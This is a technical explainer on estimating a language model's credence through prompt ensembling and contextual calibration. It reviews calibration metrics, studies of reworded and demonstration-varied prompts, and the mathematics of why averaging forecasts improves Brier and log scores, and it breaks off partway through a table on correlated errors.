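# Prompt ensembling and contextual calibration as ways of estimating a language model's credence

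## What does it mean to estimate a language model's credence from many prompts?

The probability that a large language model gives an answer shifts with the wording of the question, any worked examples before it, and the order of those examples. Prompt ensembling and contextual calibration are two ways to get a more reliable probability. In prompt ensembling, a researcher puts the same question to the model in several forms and combines the answers. In contextual calibration, the researcher also runs the prompt with a content-free input, such as "N/A", in place of the question, and divides the probabilities for the real question by those for the content-free input.

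A researcher could ask a language model "Is Canberra further south than Buenos Aires?" (It is, slightly.) The researcher could also ask "True or false: Canberra lies to the south of Buenos Aires" or "Is Buenos Aires nearer to the equator than Canberra?" Suppose the model gives the affirmative answer a probability of 0.62 with the first wording, 0.74 with the second and 0.81 with the third. Which of these numbers, if any, is the model's credence, or degree of belief, that Canberra is further south?

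Perhaps the model has a single credence behind all three answers, and each wording distorts it a little. On this view, the prompts are like repeated measurements of one hidden quantity, the latent credence, and the pooled answer is an estimate of it. Or perhaps there is no latent credence, and 0.62, 0.74 and 0.81 are simply three outputs for three inputs. Averaging may improve accuracy even then, so an improvement doesn't show that a latent credence exists.

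### How a prompt becomes a probability

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For the text so far, it computes a real number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier the token is to come next. The final layer converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, write as

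$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user can set. Suppose the only tokens are "Yes" and "No", with logits of 2 and 1. The probability of "Yes" is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.62 at 2. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as it rises without limit, all tokens approach equal probability.

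Anyone can change a language model's output probabilities by changing the temperature, which makes it awkward to treat them as degrees of belief. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not an arbitrary choice, because training shaped the probabilities at that value.

The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" seldom add up to 1, since some probability goes to other openings, such as "Well" or "The", so researchers usually rescale them. If "Yes" has 0.30 and "No" has 0.10, the answer probability of "Yes" is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. For an answer of several tokens, they multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens, each conditional on the ones before. This gives the probability of a particular phrase, but several phrases can have the same meaning. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives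 the example of a patient assessment in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same. One prompt might give these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an equivalent prompt 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of the urgent meaning is 0.60 under both prompts.

Many prompts also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples placed before the question, such as three other geography questions with their correct answers. They give the model a pattern to continue. Because the logits depend on the whole prompt, changing the examples or their order can change the answer probability.

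A researcher can also estimate a model's credence by asking it to state its confidence as a percentage, or by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials would have a confidence of about 95%. The model's stated confidence, the frequency of its answers and its answer probability may not agree.

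### Credence, and how to score a probability

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. On one traditional reading, someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim considers 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, build on this reading and define credence over classes of questions and answers with the same meaning, so by definition rewording cannot change a credence. They distinguish credence from the distribution of a model's sampled answers, and point out that much research on sampled answers tacitly assumes the two are the same. They do not assume that a model has such a credence, and Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that models have any credences.

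Whatever the answer to that, anyone who knows the facts can score the probabilities. The measures below recur throughout the literature.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Agreement between probabilities and the frequency with which the answers are right | Of 100 answers with a probability of 0.8, 80 are right |
| Brier score | Squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions; lower is better | A probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not |
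| Log score | Minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened; lower is better | A probability of 0.7 scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Gap between mean probability and share of right answers within each band of probabilities, averaged with weights for the size of the band; lower is better | 60 answers at 0.9 with 48 right, and 40 at 0.6 with 24 right: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06 |
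| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random right answer has a higher probability than a random wrong one; 0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect | Right answers at 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.2: three of four pairs are in order, so 0.75 |

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Assigning a probability of 0.01 to something that happens gives a log score of 4.6, whereas the Brier score can never exceed 1.

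AUROC measures only ranking. Halving every probability in the last row of the table would leave its AUROC at 0.75, even though the probabilities would mean something quite different. Some papers nonetheless call AUROC a measure of calibration. Similarly, Defays (2025), in *From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level of Knowledge*, notes that psychologists now widely measure calibration with the Goodman–Kruskal correlation, which also depends only on order. Readers therefore need to know which quantity improved to interpret a claim that a method "improves calibration".

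It is also easy to mistake good calibration for an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues describe a forecaster that always gives the model's overall accuracy, so if the model is right 60% of the time, it assigns 0.6 to every answer. Its calibration error is exactly zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Its Brier score is 0.24, well above the perfect score of 0, because the Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

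The measuring method matters a great deal in practice. Matta and colleagues measured the confidence of an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on 1,500 factual questions in three ways: a stated number, a rescaled probability of "True", and the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. They calculated calibration error with a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging. The agreement method had an error of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.825, while the other two had errors of 0.778 and 0.700 and AUROCs below 0.6.

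### Credence plus error

The idea that prompts measure a credence has a simple mathematical form. Convert each probability $p$ into log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and write the answer to prompt $k$ as

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_k) = \theta + e_k$$

where $\theta$ is the latent credence on the log-odds scale and $e_k$ is the error that the prompt adds. The three answers about Canberra become 0.49, 1.05 and 1.45. Their mean is 1.00, which converts back to a probability of 0.73. If the errors average out to zero, 0.73 is the estimate of the latent credence, and the three wordings were off by −0.51, +0.05 and +0.45.

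Log-odds suit this purpose because they have no upper or lower limit. An error of +0.1 would push a probability of 0.95 past 1, but adding an error of any size to the log-odds, which are zero at a probability of 0.5, still gives a valid probability. Equal steps in log-odds also correspond to smaller changes in probability near 0 and 1, so going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 33% to 50%.

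The equation leaves out any error that all the prompts share. If every wording pushes the model 0.3 towards "yes", the average over a thousand wordings is still 0.3 too high. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes, for model outputs in general, between random error, which averaging shrinks, and effects fixed by the design, such as the choice of scoring method, which averaging does not change. The paper also requires all variants of a prompt to measure the same thing, so they must have the same task, content and answer format. By that standard, the true-or-false version of the Canberra question does not belong in the set.

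Psychologists had this picture of human confidence long before anyone applied it to machines. *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence* (McKenzie, 1997) describes the common assumption that a person has a covert confidence and translates it into an overt response. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) gives an influential version. As Defays describes their model, a person experiences some degree of confidence. The model converts it to log-odds, adds a normally distributed error that is independent of the confidence, and applies a response rule to get the number that the person reports. There is evidence of such error in an experiment that Defays cites, in which people rated their confidence twice on a six-level scale and changed the rating in more than half of the cases.

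Studies of how people revise their opinions found them too cautious, while studies of calibration found them overconfident. To explain this contradiction, Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on the direction of the analysis.

A small invented example shows how random error can do this. A person judges equal numbers of statements with latent log-odds of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their covert confidence is perfectly calibrated, so each statement comes true with the matching probability, but each report is off by +1 or −1 in log-odds with equal chance. Statements with latent log-odds of 2 come true 88% of the time, but the reports for them are 0.95 or 0.73, which average 0.84, so the person looks too cautious. When the statements are grouped by report instead, the same person looks overconfident, because statements reported at 0.95 come true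 88% of the time and those reported at 0.88 come true 73% of the time.

For language models, this means that badly calibrated answers are compatible with a well-calibrated latent credence, but not that such a credence exists. Even in the human case, Harvey (1997) objected that the error theorists seemed to use "overconfidence" for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain.

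*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied a related model of noisy human judgment to language models. When language models judged the same event repeatedly, their answers varied most for middling probabilities and less for those near 0 or 1, as people's answers do. The credence-plus-error equation predicts this pattern, since an error of fixed size in log-odds changes a probability most near 0.5. A process that recalled a few instances and reported the fraction that fitted would produce the same pattern, so we cannot use it to distinguish between the two explanations.

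Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models for the probability of an event, both directly and through component probabilities from which it can be calculated. He repeated a subset of items in three wordings, and split the gap between the direct and calculated answers into a persistent part and a part due to wording. The wording part had a standard deviation of 0.16 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or roughly 4 and 15 percentage points near an even chance. Each gap combines errors from several answers, so these figures don't measure the noise in a single raw answer.

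Averaging over wordings can reduce wording noise but not the persistent part of a model's inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly equal wording noise, 0.53 and 0.50, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM, with an interval that included zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Using more wordings would remove most of GLM's inconsistency but leave Gemini's persistent part in place.

Raw answers also change with the prompt. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compared a standard prompt with one that told the model how its forecast would be scored. Across four datasets, the root-mean-square difference in probability was 0.12, ranging from 0.07 for the most stable configuration to 0.22 for a Llama model. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that the template around a question explained more of the variation in next-token logits than the question did in most of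 the models tested, which were mainly small and older. But a template can shift logits a long way without changing any answer probability, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

Stability across prompts can also be misleading. When Matta and colleagues paraphrased questions, stated confidence and the probability of "True" changed by only about 0.025, while agreement among samples changed by 0.163. The first two measures looked steady because nearly all their values were close to 1, where a change from 0.99 to 0.999 is tiny in probability but 2.3 in log-odds. The 0.163 is partly sampling noise, since with 16 samples per prompt, two agreement rates near one half differ by about 0.14 on average by chance alone.

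### Two claims about pooling

Researchers who pool a model's answers over many prompts may be making either of two claims. The weaker claim is that pooling improves scores, for example that the combined probability has a lower Brier score than the answer to a typical single prompt. Questions with known answers are enough to test this. The stronger claim is that the model has a stable credence, which each prompt measures with error and which pooling recovers. If so, different sets of equivalent prompts should lead to the same number, and that number should help predict the model's other answers.

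Research on people shows why the modest claim cannot substitute for the stronger one. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, tested separate predictions for two situations. If estimates differ only by independent error, their average may be well calibrated. If the estimates are independent of each other given the facts, their average should be highly diagnostic, meaning that it separates true claims from false ones well. Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues, in *How the "Wisdom of the Inner Crowd" Can Boost Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*, summarise later findings that averaging judgments based on the same knowledge only cancels random error and improves calibration, while averaging judgments based on different knowledge improves discrimination but worsens calibration. Averaging helps in both situations, but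 only the first resembles several noisy reports of a single credence.

A model with a hidden quantity can succeed without being a model of belief. Lee and Danileiko (2014), in *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates*, argued for combining what people know instead of the numbers they report, and their method was more accurate than the mean and the median of 145 people's estimates. But the hidden quantity for each question in their model was the true probability, not anyone's opinion of it.

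Evidence for the stronger claim has to come from the model's own answers and how consistent they are with each other. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) looks for such evidence by inferring one latent belief per case from many of a model's responses, then measuring how well that belief predicts the model's other outputs. A single direct question about the probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance for the most capable models, but much less for weak ones.

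## How is prompt ensembling done, and what does it gain?

The usual way to build a prompt ensemble is to have a language model reword the question. A researcher can also keep the question the same and vary the demonstrations, by choosing different examples or changing their order.

If the model gives probabilities, the researcher can average them across prompts. If it returns only text, as many commercial models do, the researcher can count how many times each answer appears. *SPUQ* (2024) combined reworded prompts with repeated sampling and reported that expected calibration error (ECE) fell by half on average.

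### Varying the demonstrations

Early work on ensembles with different demonstrations aimed to improve accuracy. In *Boosted Prompt Ensembles for Large Language Models*, Pitis, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with one prompt and had Codex, an OpenAI model, solve each of a few hundred practice problems several times. They picked eight problems that Codex had solved at least once but rarely, and put them into a second prompt, each with one of its correct solutions. They repeated this to build a series of prompts, each from problems that Codex rarely solved with the earlier ones, and took a majority vote over all the answers.

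On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method scored 85.2%. Prompts with randomly drawn demonstrations scored 83.2%, and repeated sampling from one prompt scored 81.0%. The three scores were much closer on a broad test of academic knowledge, at 71.2%, 70.4% and 70.2% respectively. Pitis and colleagues mention that earlier researchers found no noticeable benefit from random or reordered demonstrations over repeated sampling from one prompt.

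The prompts in a boosted ensemble are deliberately chosen to help the model solve different problems. This makes them useful for accuracy but poorly suited to measuring one credence repeatedly. Rewordings of a single question are better suited to that.

### Four ways to reword a question

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, tested rewording on three small open models: Mistral 7B and the versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The questions came from three multiple-choice science sets, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. A second copy of each model reworded the questions in one of four ways:

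- "Reword" replaces words with synonyms.
- "Rephrase" also changes the structure of the sentence.
- "Paraphrase" rebuilds the question, often heavily.
- "Expansion" makes the question longer and more detailed.

The copy saw the question but not the answer options. Yang and colleagues drew ten versions of each question, took the model's top answer to each, and used the most common answer's share of the ten as the confidence in it. The table below shows the results for Mistral 7B on ARC-Challenge. Its Brier score adds up the squared differences for all the answer options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

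| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, 100% confidence | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| Original question, answer probability | 0.742 | 0.252 | 0.503 | 0.741 |
| Reword | 0.619 | 0.120 | 0.512 | 0.846 |
| Rephrase | 0.555 | 0.125 | 0.571 | 0.817 |
| Paraphrase | 0.525 | 0.102 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| Expansion | 0.602 | 0.133 | 0.509 | 0.847 |

The first row is the main baseline, which treats the model's single answer as certain. It is very easy to beat because its other scores follow from its accuracy. Its ECE is the share of wrong answers, and its Brier score is twice that, since each wrong answer adds 1 for the option chosen and 1 for the correct option. Its AUROC is 0.5, as for any constant confidence.

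Against this baseline, expansion cut the ECE from 0.258 to 0.133. But accuracy fell from 0.742 to 0.602, and the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and accuracy, fell only from 0.517 to 0.509. On ARC-Easy, all four kinds of rewording gave Mistral a worse Brier score than the baseline. The Llama models gained more, partly because they were wrong more often, so assigning certainty to their answers hurt their scores more. Expansion lowered the smaller Llama's Brier score on ARC-Challenge from 1.034 to 0.778, which is still worse than the 0.75 from giving each of four options a probability of 0.25.

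The second row is a tougher comparison, with the answer probability from a single prompt. For each of the nine combinations of model and question set, Yang and colleagues compared this probability with the best kind of rewording, judged by Brier score. Rewording had a higher AUROC in all nine, but lower accuracy in eight and a worse Brier score in seven. They conclude that rewording gives similar calibration to using the answer probabilities. That is useful to someone who can see only the model's text, but a user who can see the probabilities would usually get a better Brier score from a single prompt.

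Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from rewordings that change the question. One original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the right option is saliva in the mouth. Mistral's expansion asks which organ or region starts the process "through enzyme secretion", and two of the wrong options begin with the word "enzymes". Yang and colleagues also suspect that some rewordings destroy the meaning. As they drew more versions, ECE and AUROC kept improving while accuracy slipped, and the Brier score was best at about five draws. However, *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

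### From vote counts to answer probabilities

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why votes over rewordings should produce sensible probabilities. In their Proposition 3.1, they state conditions under which the share of votes for an answer equals the model's own probability for that answer, even though the user never sees that probability.

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. Let $m$ be the logit of A minus the logit of B, calculated from the average of the model's internal representations of all the rewordings. The softmax function then gives A the probability

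$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Each rewording shifts the difference between the logits by some random amount $\eta$, which is the noise in the representation along the direction that separates A from B. The model gives its top answer every time, so it answers A whenever $m + \eta > 0$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the noise, the share of rewordings that lead to A is

$$P(\eta > -m) = 1 - F(-m)$$

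If the noise follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1, the vote share equals the answer probability. This bell-shaped distribution has the cumulative function $F(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the same function that turned $m$ into a probability, so the vote share is $1 - F(-m) = 1/(1+e^{-m}) = p(A)$. If $m = 1$, the answer probability is 0.73, and 73% of rewordings lead to A.

The result depends on the assumption about the noise. With mean $\mu$ and scale $s$, the vote share becomes

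$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\mu)/s}}$$

With $m = 1$ and $\mu = 0$ again, A gets 88% of the votes if the rewordings disturb the model half as much ($s = 0.5$) and 62% if they disturb it twice as much ($s = 2$). These figures match those for temperatures of 0.5 and 2 in the earlier softmax example, because the scale of the noise acts exactly like the temperature. A non-zero mean is worse because it can change which answer gets the most votes. With $s = 1$, a mean of −1 splits the votes evenly, and a mean of −2 leaves A with 27%.

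Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is generally unknown. Their Proposition 4.1 covers other scales, and also the extra noise from sampling the model's answers instead of taking the top one, through the approximation

$$\text{vote share} \approx 0.5 + \frac{p(A) - 0.5}{\sqrt{s_{\text{sampling}}^2 + s_{\text{rewording}}^2}}$$

This works only when the answer probability is near 0.5. With an answer probability of 0.95 and a total scale of 0.5, it gives a vote share of 1.4, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1.

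They plotted the noise for Mistral on ARC-Challenge with expansion, and its distribution looked roughly logistic, but their scores suggest that its scale was not 1. If the proposition held exactly, vote shares and answer probabilities would be about equally well calibrated, but the ECE was 0.133 for the vote shares and 0.252 for the answer probabilities. If Mistral was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus the ECE, which is about 0.99 for the answer probabilities and 0.74 for the vote shares. So the vote shares were flatter than Mistral's answer probabilities, and they were better calibrated because Mistral was overconfident.

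How flat they are depends partly on the temperature the researcher chooses for the rewording model. Yang and colleagues set it between 1.0 and 1.5, generally choosing the value that best balanced accuracy and calibration. A higher temperature gives more varied rewordings and hence more noise.

Like the credence-plus-error equation, the proposition leaves out any bias that all the rewordings share. The votes therefore estimate the probability for the average rewording, which may differ from the probability for the original question. Mistral's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points under expansion, so at least 14% of its answers must have changed. Noise centred on the original question is unlikely to explain a drop that large, because it would change the majority answer only by chance, mostly on questions where the model was close to undecided.

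### Keeping the original answer

A researcher can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the model's answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to set the confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulated robot always followed the original instruction. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rewordings of it, such as "lift" or "grasp" for "pick up". For each rewording, Zollo and Zemel recorded the average probability of the tokens that the model chose for its first movement. They used the mean of these 20 averages as the confidence that the robot would complete the task.

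They ran 500 trials for each set of tasks. For comparison, the last column of the table below gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the robot's overall success rate. For a success rate $r$, that score is $r(1-r)$.

| Model and tasks | ECE, original → ensemble | Brier score, original → ensemble | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 → 0.053 | 0.150 → 0.145 | 0.142 |
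| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 → 0.036 | 0.108 → 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 → 0.116 | 0.207 → 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 → 0.092 | 0.105 → 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 → 0.157 | 0.064 → 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 → 0.114 | 0.134 → 0.134 | 0.120 |

For OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks, ECE fell by 40% but the Brier score by only 3%. MolmoAct gained almost nothing on either measure. In five of the six rows, the constant forecast has a better Brier score than the ensemble, so most of these ensembles were less informative than one correct number for the whole set of tasks. The constant forecast is not a practical alternative, because a robot's user wouldn't know the success rate in advance.

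The choice of rewordings did not matter much in two studies. Zollo and Zemel gave GPT-4o-mini three instructions for rewording, two of which required it to keep the words "pick" and "place", and all three lowered OpenVLA's calibration errors. The errors generally fell as the number of rewordings rose from 1 to 20. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options of multiple-choice tests to reduce the gaps between a model's scores in different languages. It found that which model wrote the paraphrases made little difference, with the same pattern for Claude, Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5.

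Even careful rewordings can change what a model does. OpenVLA's first movement under a rewording exactly matched its first movement under the original wording in 13% of cases on the Spatial tasks, 43% on Object and 10% on Goal. The differences were usually small, and the decision to open or close the gripper matched more than 99% of the time. Each of the 20 figures is the model's probability for the movement it chose under that wording. Their average is a reasonable signal of likely success, but it mixes confidence in slightly different actions, so it is hard to interpret as an average of repeated measurements of one credence.

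Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, tried the same technique on five models that answer questions about images, with 30,514 test questions. The prompt ensembles had an average AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.185. Asking the models to state their confidence gave a better AUROC, 0.66, but a worse ECE, 0.275. On one model, InternVL3.5, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.43, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. The ensembles' average Brier score was 0.261, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The comparison did not include the same measure with a single wording, so we cannot tell how much the rewording helped.

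### Combinations fitted to known answers

A researcher can use questions with known answers to learn how to combine prompts, instead of treating them all equally. In *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, Chandler, Surve and Su (2024) wrote prompts for having a model judge whether a summary is faithful to its source. The prompts describe different checking procedures, and the model answers each with yes or no. They fed the outputs from three, five or nine prompts into 16 combining methods, which they fitted on three datasets and tested on a fourth.

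They scored the results by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones. On summaries of news articles, the best single prompt scored 69.1%, a majority vote of five prompts 69.6%, and the best fitted combination of five 71.9%. On summaries of meetings, the scores were 73.2%, 73.7% and 79.4%. The 95% intervals for the fitted combinations were about ±4 points for news and ±5 for meetings. In these comparisons, simple voting added about half a point to the best prompt, and most of the gain came from learning which prompts were more reliable.

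Some combining methods produced less reliable raw probabilities as the number of prompts grew. The ECE of naive Bayes rose from 9.2% with three prompts to 21.5% with nine. Naive Bayes treats each prompt's output as separate evidence, so it probably grew too confident when similar prompts agreed. Chandler and colleagues lowered the nine-prompt ECE to 7.2% with Platt scaling, which recalibrates the probabilities by passing them through an S-shaped curve fitted to known outcomes.

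*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) measures separately what fitting and averaging contribute. Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to set a threshold, then returns a set of options that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Smaller sets are more useful. Xin and colleagues set the threshold on original questions and tested it on reworded ones, using Qwen3-8B and five multiple-choice datasets with six options per question.

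With the model's own probabilities and a single wording, the sets contained the right answer 91.4% of the time and had 2.89 options on average. Averaging the probabilities over six wordings reduced the average size to 2.04 options, but the sets contained the right answer only 86.1% of the time, below the target. Accuracy barely changed, from 65.7% to 65.5%. The sets also became less stable. Xin and colleagues compared the set for each question with the set for its rewording, and the two differed by an average of 0.36 options with one wording and 0.58 with six.

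They got much better results by training a small neural network to predict the right answer from the model's internal states. Trained without paraphrases, the network raised accuracy to 79.8% and cut the average set to 1.37 options. Adding paraphrases to the training data brought accuracy to 80.4%. Averaging this improved network's output over six wordings left accuracy almost unchanged at 80.3%, cut the average set only from 1.36 options to 1.33, and lowered the number of options that differed from 0.20 to 0.17. So averaging made the trained network's answers more stable, but training on labelled data produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy and set size. In a separate test of the method, using six paraphrases instead of two hardly changed the size of the sets.

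### Stronger models and altered questions

Stronger models may have less variation from prompt wording for ensembling to average out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measured how often a model got a paraphrased question wrong after getting the original right. In one of its tests, this happened in 21.5% of cases for GPT-3.5 but only 4.4% for GPT-4.1. The rate for the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 23.7% to 7.8% when it reasoned before answering. These figures count only changes in the final answer, so they could miss even large shifts in probability that leave the answer the same.

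A paraphrase ensemble may also leave out the prompt changes that matter most. Dixon found that measured probabilities were largely stable under ordinary paraphrases but moved when he reordered the evidence in the prompt. An ensemble of paraphrases that all keep the same order would not reduce that effect.

Prompts that alter the question can raise or lower accuracy. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question and took a majority vote of a model's answers to them. For GPT-4, this raised accuracy on medical research questions from 68.5% to 81.8%. But it lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 77.9% on BoolQ, a set of general yes-or-no questions, and from 74.9% to 69.7% on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. Across six models and three question sets, the vote beat the plain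 question in 9 of 18 cases. The scoring counted any reply without a clear yes or no as wrong, so some of the gains may come from clearer answers. GPT-3.5 scored only 29.2% on the plain medical questions, far below what guessing yes or no would give.

A model's answers also vary when the prompt stays the same, and averaging them also helps. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the mean of ten runs of GPT-5.1 on identical forecasting questions had a Brier score of 0.142, against 0.152 for a single run. This 6.6% improvement is about twice what 20 rewordings achieved for OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks. Comparing ten rewordings with one run of the original prompt therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the change of wording.

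## Why does averaging improve any noisy forecaster?

For some scoring rules, a little algebra shows that the average of several forecasts scores at least as well as those forecasts do on average, whatever produced them. The gain from averaging GPT-5.1's repeated answers to an identical prompt can therefore be explained without reference to what the model believes.

### The Brier score of an average

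Take $m$ forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_m$ of the same event and their arithmetic mean $\bar p$, which statisticians call the linear pool. Let the outcome $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The error of each forecast is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome:

$$p_k - y = (p_k - \bar p) + (\bar p - y)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of both parts and a cross term, $2(p_k - \bar p)(\bar p - y)$. When we average over the $m$ forecasts, the cross term disappears, because $\bar p - y$ is the same for every forecast and the deviations $p_k - \bar p$ add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

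$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(p_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(p_k - \bar p)^2$$

The Brier score of the mean forecast equals the average Brier score of the individual forecasts minus their variance around the mean. Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity, called the ambiguity decomposition, in a 1994 paper on neural networks. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) includes a proof for weighted averages, so the identity also holds when a researcher gives some prompts more weight than others.

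Suppose three wordings of a question give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.7.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier scores of the three forecasts | 0.01, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.81, 0.36, 0.36 |
| Mean of these scores | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Spread of the forecasts | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Brier score of the mean forecast, 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Averaging gains 0.02 whichever outcome occurs. The spread does not depend on $y$, so a researcher can calculate the gain before the outcome is known. The formula for the spread also has no term for a latent credence.

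The identity also applies to forecasts that carry no information. Suppose a random number generator picks each forecast uniformly between 0 and 1. Its expected Brier score is 1/3, or about 0.333, whether or not the event happens. Averaging three draws lowers the expected score to 0.278 because the average varies less than a single draw. As the number of draws grows, the expected score approaches 0.25, which is the score for always forecasting 50%.

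The gain also depends on the choice of score. If error is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the forecasts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 are off by 0.3 on average when the event happens, and so is their mean. With this measure, averaging helps only if the estimates fall on both sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call bracketing. For example, one person's guess of a city's population can be too high and another's too low. But as Litvinova and colleagues point out, bracketing doesn't apply to confidence in a categorical answer. Probabilities can't fall on both sides of an outcome of 0 or 1, because those are the ends of the scale. Averaging still improves the Brier score, because squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total.

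### The log score

Plotted against the probability of what happened, the log score is a convex curve, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. By Jensen's inequality, the height of a convex curve at the average of several points is at most the average of its heights at those points. If $q_k$ is the probability that forecast $k$ gave to what happened, then

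$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} q_k\right) \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left(-\ln q_k\right)$$

The linear pool therefore never has a worse log score than its members' average, but the size of the gain now depends on the outcome. With forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the members' average log score is 0.376 if the event happens, and the pool's is 0.357, a gain of 0.02. If the event does not happen, the scores are 1.378 and 1.204, a gain of 0.17. The gain is larger in that case because the 0.9 forecast gave a probability of only 0.1 to what happened, and pooling makes that forecast less extreme.

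Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) show in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the log score has an exact identity like the one for the Brier score, but only when forecasts are combined by their normalised geometric mean, also called the logarithmic pool. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging the log-odds. In the example, it gives 0.73 instead of 0.70, and the gain is 0.06 whichever answer is correct. Wood and colleagues complain that researchers often cite Krogh and Vedelsby's identity to explain why all ensembles work, although it covers only squared error and the arithmetic mean.

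### Why the gains level off

Ten prompts do not give ten times the benefit of one, because their errors are related. Let the error of a forecast be its distance from the event's true chance of happening. Suppose that each prompt's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two prompts have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of $m$ errors is made up of $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the mean error:

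$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. The table shows the variance that remains, as a share of the variance for one prompt.

| Number of prompts | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
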